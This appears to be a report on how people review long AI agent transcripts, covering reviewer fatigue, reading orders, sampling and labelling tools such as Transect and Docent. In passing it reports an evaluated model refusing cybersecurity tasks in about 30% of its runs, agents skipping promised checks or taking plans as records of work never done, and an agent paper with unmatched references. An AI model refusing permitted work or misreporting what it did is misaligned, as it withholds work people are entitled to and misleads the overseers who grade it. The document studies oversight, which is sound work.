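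The finding only partly held up in later experiments. *Do Long Radiology Workdays Affect Nodule Detection in Dynamic CT Interpretation?* (Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues, 2012) tested 44 readers on chest scans before and after work and again found lower accuracy afterwards. However, *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) reports that the loss came from the trainees, who fell from 79% to 75%, while the experienced radiologists showed no difference. In a third experiment, 20 radiologists who had worked for eight hours were as good at detecting major fractures as 20 rested radiologists. The largest drop, from 0.926 to 0.806, was among 12 radiologists tested after an overnight shift. Lack of sleep probably mattered as much there as the hours of reading.

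Hospital records suggest that errors become more common late in long shifts. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe a study in which ten trainees worked shifts of more than ten hours. The trainees made major errors in 2% of their reports during the last two hours, compared with 1% earlier. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* cites another study, in which radiologists' errors occurred on average nine hours into a shift and peaked between 10 and 12 hours.

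Hospitals can apparently avoid some effects of fatigue. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* describes a hospital that caps shifts at 12 hours and schedules rest before and after night shifts. Supervisors there corrected trainees' reports no more often at night than by day. The trainees also had fewer reports to write per hour at night, so the rest periods may not explain the result.

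Tired readers don't always become more lenient, either. RSNA's *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs* describes data from Rhode Island in which radiologists with five years' experience or less became more likely to recall women as the day went on. Their odds of recall rose by 11.5% an hour on three-dimensional mammograms. The English and Norwegian readers became less likely to recall women as a session went on. A review team therefore can't correct for fatigue simply by making late verdicts harsher.

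### Marking a pile of student work

Grading an assignment is more like grading an agent's decision than searching for a tumour, because the grader has to weigh quality. In *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, Pei, Wang and Li (2023) studied marks recorded in Canvas, a course management system, at a large American university. Their main analysis used about 10 million marks given by people. Assignments in positions 50 to 60 of a grader's queue scored 0.2 standard deviations lower than the first ten, and graders' comments on them were more negative and less polite.

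Pei and colleagues argue that the harsher marking did not come from graders getting better at spotting mistakes, because students whose work was graded late in the queue asked for regrades more often, even after the team controlled for the score. Regrade requests are an indirect measure of grading quality, but it is hard to think of a better one at this scale.

The order was not random, so weaker work may have ended up later. By default, Canvas sorts students by surname, which allowed a further test. Students with surnames late in the alphabet did worse when graders went from A to Z and better when graders went from Z to A, which suggests that the order itself affects marks. The size of this effect is unclear because the paper's text gives the disadvantage for surnames from U to Z as about 0.15 standard deviations, but its chart extends only to 0.02. If the chart is right, much of the 0.2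 gap may have other causes, such as graders leaving weak work until last.

Pei and colleagues cite two smaller grading studies that found no significant link between order and score. Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, report the opposite trend across many kinds of evaluation, with later items more often receiving better ratings.

Wang and Pananjady also describe evidence for the third effect, a drifting standard, in which earlier verdicts influence later ones. Judges and loan officers tend to follow one decision with its opposite. Job interviewers who have been generous to earlier candidates grade the next one more harshly. A transcript reviewer who has just excused four doubtful choices might likewise fault the fifth because a criticism seems due.

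### The parole-board study

The best-known evidence for taking breaks comes from Israeli parole boards. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges. The judges ruled in prisoners' favour about 65% of the time at the start of a session and almost never at the end. After a break for food, the rate returned to about 65%.

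In the same year, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard objected that the parole boards did not hear cases in random order. The boards tried to finish the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who win parole less often, usually came last. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they took legal representation into account.

Favourable rulings took longer than refusals, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will end most sessions with short cases, which are mostly refusals, however alert the judge is. Andreas Glöckner showed by simulation in 2016 that this alone could produce part of the drop in favourable rulings. The psychologist Daniël Lakens argued in 2017 that the effect is also too large to be believable, because an effect of nearly two standard deviations would be obvious in daily life without a study.

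The study is therefore poor evidence for any particular schedule of breaks, but Glöckner's objection also applies to transcripts. If a reviewer puts off the hard decisions until after lunch, their grades will vary with the time of day, and someone who analyses the grades later could mistake the pattern for fatigue.

### Where the 60-to-90-minute rule comes from

Programmers often hear that they should stop reviewing code after 60 to 90 minutes. Michael Fagan, who introduced formal code inspections at IBM, gave an early version of this advice in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976). He wrote that inspection teams seemed to find fewer errors after two hours and to recover after doing something else. He recommended sessions of at most two hours, and no more than two a day. Fagan was reporting what he had observed in practice and did not back it with an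 experiment.

The shorter limit became popular through *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006) by Jason Cohen, whose company, SmartBear, sold software for code review. Cohen based it on an experiment by Dunsmore, Roper and Wood, in which students inspected a program containing known defects. The students found defects at a steady rate for about an hour and then found few or none. The data the book is known for, from about 2,500 reviews at Cisco, mainly concern how much code people reviewed and how fast.

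That levelling-off is weak evidence of fatigue. The program was short and had a fixed number of defects, so the students may have stopped finding them because they had finished reading or had found all they could. A reviewer reading a long transcript keeps reaching new material, and the experiment doesn't show that they would stop finding faults in it after an hour. Sixty to 90 minutes is a reasonable habit, but a team has no good reason to reject a review because the reader went on for two hours.

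### Choosing sessions, breaks and order

Of the three effects, the change in speed and verdicts has the best support. It appears in two national screening programmes with millions of readings, and probably in the Canvas marks, although the direction of the change differs. There is some evidence that readers, especially less experienced ones, lose accuracy after a full day or a night shift, but little evidence that they do so within a two-hour session. A drifting standard is well documented in hiring, courts and lending, but these studies do not show how large the drift would be when one person grades a single agent's decisions.

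Judging by other professions, then, reviewers can probably read for up to two hours without losing accuracy. The 80 minutes in the schedule below is a judgement. It leaves room to run over when the agent is mid-task and gives the reviewer less to remember when writing notes. Reviewers who are still absorbed after 80 minutes can continue, since the screening evidence supports letting experts choose their own breaks. Interrupting a reviewer who is following an argument may do more harm than another 15 minutes of reading.

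Breaks also affect verdicts. Breast-screening readers in England recalled about 5% of women at the start of a working day, about 4.7% after any break of at least 20 minutes, and fewer as each session went on. If transcript reviewers behave the same way, they will grade a doubtful decision more harshly just after a break than just before one. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend long, uninterrupted sessions, partly because false alarms rise again after breaks. A transcript team may prefer shorter sessions with more breaks, because a false alarm only requires a second look at a few turns, whereas a missed fault may never be noticed.

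To avoid uneven verdicts, a reviewer can separate reading from final grading. The reviewer has to read the transcript roughly in sequence to follow it, but can grade the decision points afterwards in any order. Grading them in random order keeps the tired or impatient grades from all falling on the late decisions. KQED reports that Canvas added a similar option for graders in May 2024. Grading afterwards also lets the reviewer compare decisions with one another. Wang and Pananjady note that comparisons work better than separate scores in some kinds of grading, but that people can't make them when items appear once and vanish. A transcript reviewer can make them because the decision points stay in the transcript.

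*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls for organisations to train people who oversee AI agents to recognise fatigue, and to rotate them so they stay attentive. It is a position paper, and none of the field studies above tested rotation. For a single transcript, it seems better to have one reviewer alternate between tasks than to bring in a new reader, who would have to reconstruct everything the last one knew. The reviewer can spend an hour checking a script or grading earlier decisions and then return to reading.

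### A schedule for a 16-hour transcript

A transcript of about 300,000 tokens takes 16 hours to read at 238 words a minute. The following plan spreads it over four days, with three 80-minute blocks of reading a day. The plan is a judgement based on the evidence above, and nobody has tested it.

| Time | Work |
|---|---|
| 9:00–10:20 | Read |
| 10:20–10:30 | Write notes |
| 10:30–10:50 | Break |
| 10:50–12:10 | Read |
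| 12:10–12:20 | Write notes |
| 12:20–13:20 | Lunch |
| 13:20–14:40 | Read |
| 14:40–14:50 | Write notes |
| 14:50–15:10 | Break |
| 15:10–16:10 | Grade the day's decision points in random order |

The review takes 22 working hours rather than 16 because notes and grading also take time. A fourth block each day would finish the transcript in three days, but with its notes and break it would lengthen the day to about nine hours, by which point errors were becoming common among radiologists. The reviewer would also still have an hour of grading to do after the extra block.

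Each block covers about 19,000 words, or 25,000 tokens. The reviewer should write down the turn reached at the end of each block to see whether the pace is changing. English mammogram readers were working about a third faster by the 200th woman's mammogram. A transcript reviewer who speeds up as much will go from 238 words a minute to nearly 320 and may not notice. The reviewer may be faster because they know the project better or because a stretch contains more text that needs only a glance. If neither explains the change, the reviewer should reread a few of the later turns slowly to check for anything they missed.

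The best place to break is after the agent has received a result and responded to it. A reviewer who stops between the two will come back to the agent's decision without a fresh memory of the evidence behind it. If an episode runs far past 80 minutes, the next best place to break is before the next experiment starts.

Before each break, the reviewer should write enough to resume without rereading. The most important entries concern things that have not happened yet, because a promised check that the agent never ran leaves no turn to stumble on later. An invented example:

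> I stopped at turn 212. The agent is rerunning the baseline because one run crashed. At turn 180 it promised a test on held-out data and hasn't done it. At turn 195 it dropped the second method after one failed run, with 31 hours and over half the budget left. My provisional grade is poor, and I'm fairly sure of it. I still don't know whether the agent ever saw the warning in the log at turn 188.

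The reviewer should write down a provisional grade on reaching the agent's decision, before reading about its outcome. Otherwise the outcome will influence the grade. In the last hour of the day, the reviewer returns to the passage and settles the grade. From the second day on, it is worth regrading one or two decisions from earlier days without looking at the old grades. If the new grades are consistently harsher or more lenient, the reviewer's standard has probably changed, and the reviewer should go back over the earlier decisions before continuing.

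### A second day or a second reader

Continuing another day helps a reviewer who is tired or hasn't finished. It helps much less if the reviewer has misunderstood the method or doesn't regard a certain kind of shortcut as a fault, because they will probably make the same judgement again.

Second readers catch a good deal that a single expert misses. In about one in eight readings of mammograms with cancer in the Norwegian data, the radiologist missed a cancer that the other radiologist caught. The pattern was similar in a randomised trial of screening for systematic reviews, where researchers check thousands of abstracts for relevant studies. Single screeners missed 13% of the relevant studies, and pairs missed 3% (Gartlehner et al., 2020, *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*). The trial compared one screener with two, so it does not show whether people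 screen worse after they have read many abstracts.

The low agreement in *LongRCA Bench* suggests that agent transcripts leave more room for disagreement than abstracts do. Adding a second reader is therefore a better use of time than giving the first reviewer a second day when the overall verdict depends on one or two contested decisions, when the first reviewer lacks expertise in part of the project, or when a deadline would force them to read late into the evening. The second reader should grade before seeing the first reader's verdicts.

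A full second reading takes another 22 hours. The second reader could instead read only the opening instructions, the list of decision points and the turns around each one, which might take half a day. That is enough to check the first reviewer's grades, but it will rarely reveal a decision that the first reviewer left off the list.

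## Skimming, sampling and the order of reading

A reviewer can read a 300,000-token transcript in full over four days, but would have to leave most of a 13-million-token run unread. The grades then depend on which parts the reviewer reads and in what order. The skimming experiments described here used students and magazine articles, and the studies of how people read agents' output mostly concern users who didn't have to grade it. Two projects involved systematic reading of agent transcripts, but neither compared reading orders.

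### How people skim

In 1999 Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card published information foraging theory, which compares a reader to an animal looking for food. The longer an animal stays in a patch of berries, the more slowly it finds them, and at some point it does better by moving on. Under Charnov's marginal value theorem (1976), the best moment to leave is when the current rate of gain has fallen to the average rate for the whole trip, including travel time between patches. If travel takes longer, the animal should stay longer in each patch. For a reader, the patch is a paragraph, a page or a document, and the gain is useful information.

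Duggan and Payne (2009) use this idea in *Text Skimming* to explain how people read when they have too little time. They propose that skimmers satisfice, or settle for what is good enough. A skimmer reads until useful information comes too slowly, then jumps to the start of the next paragraph or section. The skimmer has to notice this slowdown but doesn't need to know in advance which passages matter.

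Eye tracking in one of their experiments fits this account. Skimmers spent more time on the first half of each paragraph than on the second, on paragraphs near the top of a page than on those lower down, and on early pages than on late ones. Nearly all of them went through the pages in order, apart from occasional returns. Duggan and Payne (2011), in *Skim reading by satisficing*, reanalysed the eye movements and concluded that skimmers had focused on the most important information.

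Skimming this way suits magazine articles because their writers tend to put the main point first. Agent transcripts have no such convention. A turn may open by restating the plan and change it in the last sentence, and the only important number in a tool's output may be on its final line. A reviewer who moves on when the text becomes less useful will sensibly skip many installation messages, but may also skip the one draft in which the agent removed a failed experiment.

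Reading faster can't replace choosing what to skip. *So Much to Read, So Little Time* (Rayner, Schotter and colleagues, 2016) reviews the research on speed reading. Elizabeth Schotter advises people to ask for evidence from anyone who offers to double or triple their reading speed with no loss of understanding (Association for Psychological Science, *Speed Reading Promises Are Too Good to Be True, Scientists Find*).

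### What skimmers keep and what they lose

In Duggan and Payne's first experiment, 32 students had a little over five minutes for each article of about 3,200 words. Reading a whole article in that time would have required 600 words a minute. Each student skimmed one article freely and read half of another at normal speed, then judged whether 54 statements covering the whole of each article were true. The table gives d′, a measure of how well they could tell true statements from false ones.

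| Type of statement | Skimmed the whole article | Read half of it |
|---|---|---|
| Important ideas | 1.67 | 1.13 |
| Minor details | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Inferences from details | 1.38 | 1.21 |

Only the difference for important ideas was statistically reliable. Skimming the whole article worked better than reading half of it for learning the main points, with no other measurable difference. This is discouraging for anyone grading decisions, because the verdict often depends on a detail or an inference. Someone skimming the TabPFN transcript would probably learn that the agent had tried several signals and given up. To grade the decision to give up, they would also need to notice that the experiments used artificially shifted data and infer that this made them weak evidence.

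Skimmers were also more likely to answer "true", even when the statement was false. They accepted 40% of the false statements about minor details, compared with 32% after reading half the article. If this carries over to transcripts, a reviewer who skims will too easily accept a plausible account of what the agent did.

The students who skimmed also had no better idea of where things were. They picked the correct page for 22% of important sentences, compared with 23% for those who read half the article. A reviewer should therefore write down turn numbers during a first pass rather than rely on being able to find a passage again.

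The advantage of skimming depends on the comparison. In a second experiment, some students saw only the first half of every paragraph and others only the second half. Their d′ for important ideas was 1.27 and 1.21, compared with 1.42 for skimmers, and the differences were not reliable. The benefit in the first experiment may have come mostly from spreading the reading across the article, and less from skill at spotting important ideas. The later eye-movement analysis suggests that skill played a larger part. Either way, a fixed rule such as reading the start of every turn has a good chance of matching free skimming, and it lets colleagues know exactly what the reviewer has seen.

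Awkward navigation can cancel the benefit of skimming. When Duggan and Payne arranged the pages in a hierarchy and let readers move only up and down it, skimmers did no better than people who read half the pages (1.19 versus 1.22). When neighbouring pages were linked, skimmers again did better (1.44 versus 1.05). Transcripts that keep each sub-agent in a separate file could cause the same difficulty.

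### How people read agents' work

*I'm Not Reading All of That* (Catalan, Monderin and colleagues, 2026) takes its title from a remark by one of the four software engineers in the study. The engineers, who worked at the same company, asked a coding agent to write a script that copied data between Excel files. All of them concentrated while planning the task. Once the agent began to work and text filled the screen, two looked around the room. Afterwards none could say how many functions the script contained, and only two could explain what the first one did. The engineer who looked most closely at the process did so because the output was wrong. Four people doing one easy task can't show how common this is, but the study shows how an engaged reader may drift into checking only the result.

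Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. They rarely watched an agent while it worked. When they reviewed its work afterwards, many relied on four shortcuts:

- treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done
- taking passing tests as proof that the code was correct
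- glancing over outputs, explanations and summaries for anything odd
- trusting the agent where they lacked the knowledge to check it

Some developers did read closely, including one who reported reading and approving every line of code for serious projects. The shortcuts are also easier to justify for these developers than for a grader, because the developers gave agents small tasks and could run the result. A grader who took the Personas agent's plan as a record of its work would credit the agent with exploration it never did.

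A reviewer's visible activity and confidence are both poor signs of a thorough check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks to do with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not reveal. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 cases with a recorded outcome. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the solution was right at 4 or 5 out of 5.

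Most of them had tried to check. In one task, the code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not expose the defect, but testing a charge with an equal refund would. Participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 of the 71 cases, but in five of those they missed what it meant. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not. Part of that difference must be repair time, so it doesn't prove that slower reading finds more defects.

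A visible failure seemed to make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the result is tentative. A transcript reviewer who has just caught the agent in an error may likewise become less careful after reading one sound episode.

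All these people were users or study participants with a product to deliver, and most of what they read was code. An appointed grader has more time and a clearer duty to look at the process. Reading order still affects what a grader comes across. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate a computer. The choice of method had more effect on whether people encountered problematic actions than on whether they could correct them.

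### From start to finish

Reading in order is the fairest way to grade a decision, because at each turn the reviewer has roughly the same information the agent had. The reviewer reads the instructions first, then provisionally grades each decision before seeing how it turned out.

When reviewers read in order, late decisions are the most likely to get too little attention. A reviewer with 20 hours for the TabPFN orchestrator would stop at about turn 155 of 580. Reviewers who see the deadline coming will speed up instead, and even the students who read half an article at their normal pace spent longer on its first pages than on its last. Reading in order also makes it easy to miss that the agent never did something it said it would do, unless the reviewer keeps a list of those promises.

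### Backwards from a failure

A reviewer who wants to know why a run failed can start at the end. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTracer*, used this method to label failed runs in a collection of 3,326 coding-agent transcripts. The annotator works as follows:

1. Start from the output of the failing test.
2. Find the step just before it whose action or output produced the error.
3. Ask which earlier decision led to that step, and go there.
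4. Repeat until the preceding steps contain no error, or until the cause has nothing to do with the agent's earlier decisions.

The chain ends at what Li and colleagues call the error-critical step, the earliest decision that set off the failure. The annotator then classifies it, for example as a wrong hypothesis, an edit in the wrong place or a misread test result. Two people independently labelled a random 15% of the transcripts, and their agreement on this step had a kappa of 0.73.

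That is good agreement for such a difficult judgement, and much better than the exact matches in *LongRCA Bench* would suggest, although the two projects measured agreement differently. Conditions were also favourable, because the annotators were the researchers, had the correct solution and could enter the software environment to check doubtful cases. Each annotator also read every run of a given task, across 15 combinations of model and software. Runs averaged only about 20 to 44 steps, depending on the software.

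Open-ended research has no failing test to trace back from, so the reviewer has to start from a weak claim in the final paper. In the TabPFN run, a reviewer could start from the conclusion that no usable signal exists and trace it back to the agent's decision to write up a negative result, then to the failed experiments, and then to the choice of artificially shifted data. This would uncover a serious fault in a few hours. The reviewer would probably still miss that the agent never resumed exploring in the days it had left, because no single step produced that failure.

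Reviewers who read backward from a failure also miss decisions, good or bad, that did not affect the outcome. If two independent faults contributed to the failure, a reviewer who traces one may never find the other.

Reading backward creates a larger problem for grading, because the reviewer sees the outcome first and each decision then looks like the cause of a failure. CodeTracer's rules also lean toward finding fault, since annotators mark ambiguous steps as incorrect by default. That default is reasonable for locating causes but would be unfair for grading judgement. A team can have one reviewer read backward to find the decisions, then have a second, who doesn't know how the run ended, grade each one using only the record up to that turn.

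### Outwards from decision points

Here the reviewer first lists the decision points and then reads around each one. The reviewer reads backward from the decision to find the options and evidence the agent had, and should then give a provisional grade before reading about the consequences. The reviewer then reads forward to see what the agent did next, stopping when more reading no longer changes the reviewer's understanding of the decision.

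Reading only the turns around each decision point still takes a long time. With three turns on either side of a decision, the reviewer reads seven turns, which is about 13,000 words in the TabPFN orchestrator's transcript and takes 54 minutes. Thirty decision points would take 27 hours, compared with 75 hours for the whole transcript. The relevant evidence may also be a hundred turns earlier or in a sub-agent's record.

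The method misses whatever is not on the list. Changes of plan are easy to list because the agent usually announces them. The agent may say nothing when it keeps a default setting, skips a promised check or continues with a method that has stopped working. Reviewers can also easily overlook choices made inside sub-agents. It can help to list each rule in the opening instructions and each promise in the agent's plan, then look for the place where the agent should have acted on it.

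### Random samples of turns

Reading turns at random protects against the reviewer's own ideas of where the faults will be. It is a poor way to find a few important decisions, though. Suppose that two of the orchestrator's 580 turns determined the result. That is a plausible number, as Transect labelled just two turns in the TabPFN run as hypothesising. A random 10% sample contains 58 turns and leaves out 522. The chance that it includes at least one of the two is:

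1 − (522/580) × (521/579) = 0.19

So the reviewer would spend about seven and a half hours reading and have a 19% chance of seeing at least one of the two turns and a 1% chance of seeing both. The reviewer would have to read 170 turns for an even chance of seeing at least one, and 450 turns, over three quarters of the transcript, for a 95% chance.

A reviewer can read a faulty turn and still miss the fault. If reviewers recognise half of the faults in the turns they read, the 19% falls to about 10%. Half may be optimistic for turns read without their context.

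Stratifying the sample means dividing the turns into groups and sampling each group separately. Taking 10% of every phase of the project hardly helps, because each turn still has a one-in-ten chance of being read. It helps more to read a larger share of the groups where important decisions are likely. In this invented example, the turns can be grouped by phase, with 60 spent exploring and 520 on everything else. Or the reviewer can flag the 40 turns that follow an event such as a failed experiment or a change of plan, and treat those as a group. Every plan in the table has the reviewer read 58 turns.

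| Sampling plan | Both important turns in the favoured group | One in it | Neither in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, no favoured group | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| 30 of the 60 exploration turns, 28 of the other 520 | 75% | 53% | 10% |
| All 40 flagged turns, 18 of the other 540 | 100% | 100% | 7% |

The percentages are the chances of reading at least one of the two important turns. A good guess about where those turns are greatly raises the chance, but a bad guess lowers it below that of random sampling. For coding agents, Li and colleagues provide some help with the guess. They found that software setup faults came early in the runs, while wrong hypotheses and edits in the wrong place came mostly during later repair and testing. Research agents may follow a different pattern.

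A small random sample is still worth adding to another method, to check that method's list of important decisions. If a reviewer reads 58 random turns and finds no important decision missing from the list, that is some reassurance, but at 95% confidence as many as 27 of the 580 turns could still contain one. Random turns are better for estimating how often common events happen, such as failed commands. They are nearly useless for finding faults of omission, because no single turn contains them.

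### A fast pass followed by a slow one

On the fast pass, the reviewer goes through the whole transcript and marks possible decision points by turn number, without grading anything. This would take about six hours if the reviewer read the first 150 words of each of the orchestrator's 580 turns. On the slow pass, the reviewer reads the marked places in full. If there are 30 of them and each takes 54 minutes, the two passes take 33 hours in total, less than half the time needed for a complete reading.

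This order is the most practical of the five for a long run because the list of decisions comes from the whole transcript rather than from the agent's closing account or the reviewer's guesses. It can miss a decision that looks routine at the start of the turn. It will also miss faults that appear only when the reader combines details from distant turns. The student skimmers did no better at this kind of inference than people who had read half the article. Reading the last few lines of each turn as well as the first would catch some changes of plan, but it would take more hours.

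The fast pass also reveals how the run ended. To limit this foreknowledge, the reviewer can divide the transcript at natural breaks and complete both passes on one part before opening the next, without knowing what happens in later parts. Alternatively, a colleague can make the fast pass and hand over only the turn numbers.

### Reading a sample and counting the rest

A team with thousands of transcripts has to sample whole runs as well as turns within them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* summarises a study in which nine models each attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts. Many exceeded 10,000 words. If they were all that length, a person would need nearly 4,500 hours to read them.

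The UK AI Security Institute first had people read a selection of failed runs from ten tasks. They noticed that some models refused the work outright, others gave up after a while and asked the user for help, and several had habits of their own, such as switching back and forth between approaches. The team then used programs to find out how common these behaviors were.

Simple counts revealed the most serious problem. About 30% of the runs by one model, labelled B4, were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in those runs were some version of a refusal. It usually entered these refusals with the tool meant for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The model had not engaged with the task in at least 30% of its runs, so its low score could not be used to judge its ability.

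Searches for set phrases supported this, finding refusal text in 30% of B4's runs and 10% of those by another model, B5. For less predictable wording, the team had a language model check individual messages from a subset of runs for a given statement. This was more reliable than giving the model the whole transcript at once.

The readers discovered which faults to look for, and the counts showed that these were too frequent to ignore. But the initial reading covered only failed runs, so it might have missed faults that occurred mainly in successful ones, such as getting the right answer by an illegitimate route. The team also had no sampling procedure that could put an upper limit on how common an unseen fault might be, which it acknowledges as a shortcoming.

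The same combination can help with a single long transcript. After reading a sample of turns, a reviewer might count how often the agent checked its remaining budget or reran a failed experiment unchanged. Counting works when the behaviour leaves a regular trace in the text, as refusals do because models word them in much the same way each time. A poor choice of experiment has no standard wording, so someone still has to read the surrounding turns to judge it.

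## Timeline views, search and machine-made labels

A reviewer has to find a decision among hundreds of turns before grading it. Navigation tools help by marking events in a transcript, labelling what the agent was doing, and linking each mark or label to its turn. The evidence on these tools comes from agent transcripts, but the tools' makers produced most of it. They show what their tools can find but seldom measure how much the tools miss.

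### How Transect builds a timeline

Pilditch and colleagues published Transect in October 2026 as open-source software. Their paper describes version 0.2.0, which processes a finished run in five stages:

1. Ingest: Transect converts the logs to a common format and numbers the models' outputs in order.
2. Select: The user chooses a task and one or more attempts at it. By default Transect takes the earliest successful attempt, so anyone studying failures has to choose the attempts themselves.
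3. Scan: Programs called scanners go through the transcript and extract facts or assign labels.
4. Store: Transect saves the results in tables, with a row for each turn, phase, event or sub-agent.
5. Render: Transect turns the tables into a report with a timeline.

The charts on the timeline all use the turn number as their horizontal axis. For the TabPFN run, the report stacks six layers: two bands of activity labels, new references, sub-agent launches and returns, messages from the human operator, and the size of the orchestrator's context. A reviewer can see, for example, that a compaction came just before a change of activity, and open both turns.

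The axis shows the order of turns but not how long they took. A turn in which the agent waited hours for an experiment takes up as much room as one in which it listed some files. A reviewer might not notice that the Personas agent stopped exploring early, so anyone grading the use of time also needs the timestamps.

Structural scanners extract facts that the log already records, such as compactions, operator messages and the tokens used in each turn. They don't call a language model, so they involve little interpretation, but they can't find an event that is missing from the log. Judged scanners send parts of the transcript to a language model, which picks labels from a list. One built-in judged scanner divides the run into phases. Another labels sub-agents, by default using only their instructions and not what they did.

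The user writes the list of labels and definitions in a configuration file called a Spec and uses it for every run of the same kind of test. Pilditch and colleagues recommend fixing the list before analysing runs for comparison. An analyst who keeps changing the categories after seeing the results may, even with good intentions, settle on ones that support a favourite explanation. But a fixed list may have no place for unexpected behaviour, so Transect adds "none of the above" to the lists for its built-in scanners. A run with many such labels probably needs a better list.

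By default, the phase scanner gives the model only the first 300 characters of each turn's message, or about 50 words, and 300 characters of its reasoning. Some turns inherit a label from a neighbour, so an unbroken band of colour can include turns the model never judged. For the TabPFN run, the team wrote its own scanners, which supplied the full text of each output and up to three outputs on either side. Transect's default settings are unlikely to produce labels of the same quality.

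Each phase in the report has a card with its label, a short model-written summary, and excerpts from the transcript. The reviewer can open the full transcript in a separate viewer from the card. Transect also stores the prompt, the input and the model's answer behind each label. These links matter more for grading than the labels, because the evidence for a verdict is in the transcript's turns.

### What the timeline showed about the TabPFN run

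Pilditch and colleagues used two lists of labels. One had ten general research activities, such as hypothesising, experiment design and debugging. The other had tasks specific to this paper, such as thinking of solutions, building benchmarks and self-review. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled all 580 orchestrator outputs five times with each list, and the timeline shows the most common label for each output.

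The run began with a long setup, during which the operator sent many messages about permissions. Most of the early literature work came after that. In the middle, the agent alternated between building benchmarks, testing detectors and trying to disprove its own claims. Towards the end, it drafted and reviewed the manuscript.

Only two of the 580 outputs received the label "Hypothesising", compared with 56 for "Reflecting" and 27 for "Evidence interpretation". None received "Analysis design". Pilditch and colleagues suggest that the agent may have formed few hypotheses, or that the scanner may have missed some because it gives each turn only one label.

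The two labelled turns give some support to the second explanation. In both, the agent planned theoretical work on a detector it had already proposed. The definition of "Hypothesising" includes proposing a new approach, so the original proposal should have received the label too, unless it came from a sub-agent, whose outputs these labels don't cover. The proposal may well have been in a turn that was mostly other work.

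The list specific to the paper shows where the tokens went:

| Activity | Tokens of new work | Share of 14.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 7.8 million | 54% |
| Writing the manuscript | 2.9 million | 20% |
| Engineering unrelated to the research | 2.2 million | 15% |
| Thinking of solutions | about 22,000 | 0.15% |
| Everything else | about 1.6 million | 11% |

"New work" includes both text an agent writes and text it reads for the first time. When a new sub-agent opens the manuscript, the whole manuscript counts again, which inflates the self-review figure. A sub-agent's tokens also count toward the activity of the turn that launched it, so an idea a sub-agent had while reviewing would count as self-review.

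The true figure for thinking of solutions would still have to be many times higher to change the overall picture. The shadow-evaluation team also read the logs and found thorough negative results and few new ideas, which fits that picture. But token counts don't measure how good a decision was. An agent can write down a good idea in 200 tokens, and a long review may be a sensible use of a budget that would otherwise go unused.

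Events that are close together on the axis may also be unrelated. A new phase began within three steps of 18 of the 57 operator messages, but this doesn't show that the messages changed what the agent was doing. The run has 129 phases, and if the changes between them fell at random, about half of all turns would have one within the next three. Phase changes therefore followed the messages less often than expected by chance, probably because many of the messages arrived during the long setup.

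A check of the references gave the reviewer more definite leads. Of the 46 references in the agent's paper, 18 had no match in three public databases, compared with four of the 69 in the human paper. A missing match doesn't prove that the agent invented a reference, but a reviewer can look up all 18 in an afternoon.

### Why repeatable labels can be wrong

All five passes gave the same research-activity label to 474 of the 580 turns, or 81.7%. The figure for the other list was 82.1%. These percentages measure the labels' repeatability but not their validity, since a model can give the same wrong answer five times.

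If a turn contains 1,500 words of code and one sentence suggesting that the detector fails because the shifts are artificial, the model may label the turn "Research engineering" on every pass. That label fits most of the turn, but a reviewer who filters the timeline for hypotheses will miss the sentence.

More passes can't solve this, because each one uses the same model, text and definitions. Pilditch and colleagues also name Claude Opus 4.7 as both the agent and the judge, so the judge may miss the same things as the agent. Using several models would reduce that risk, although they can make the same errors too. Transect can have a model recheck doubtful labels, but this model is given the original answer, so its agreement isn't independent.

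High agreement can also hide poor coverage. In a separate analysis of why the agents opened one another's files, the five passes agreed on 78% of the model's labels, but the model labelled only 214 of the 922 cases. Simple rules labelled another 150, and the purpose of the remaining 558 stayed unclear.

Disagreement between passes is more informative because it shows which labels are doubtful. "Reflecting" and "Evidence interpretation" were among the less stable labels here. Transect also offers a test that replaces the category names with neutral codes but keeps the definitions. If this changes many more labels than an ordinary repeat does, the model may be relying on the everyday meaning of a name like "Reflecting" rather than its definition.

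To measure validity, people have to label some of the same turns without seeing the model's labels. In this invented example, a reviewer samples 30 of the 83 turns labelled "Reflecting" or "Evidence interpretation" and finds a new hypothesis in six of them. That suggests about 17 of the 83 contain one, although the true number could plausibly be from 9 to 29. Even if both "Hypothesising" labels are right and the remaining categories contain no hypotheses, the scanner would have found only two of about 19. At the run's average turn length, the 30 turns would take just under four hours to read.

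### Searching and grouping with Docent

Transect maps individual runs in detail, whereas Docent, from the research lab Transluce, mainly looks for patterns across many runs. In Docent's original version, the user described a behaviour, a language model searched each transcript for it, and Docent grouped the results. At launch, Transluce reported that Docent had revealed missing software packages in a cybersecurity benchmark's environment. Adding them raised GPT-4o's solve rate from 68.6% to 78%. Before the fix, a reviewer might have blamed the agent for failures that the environment caused.

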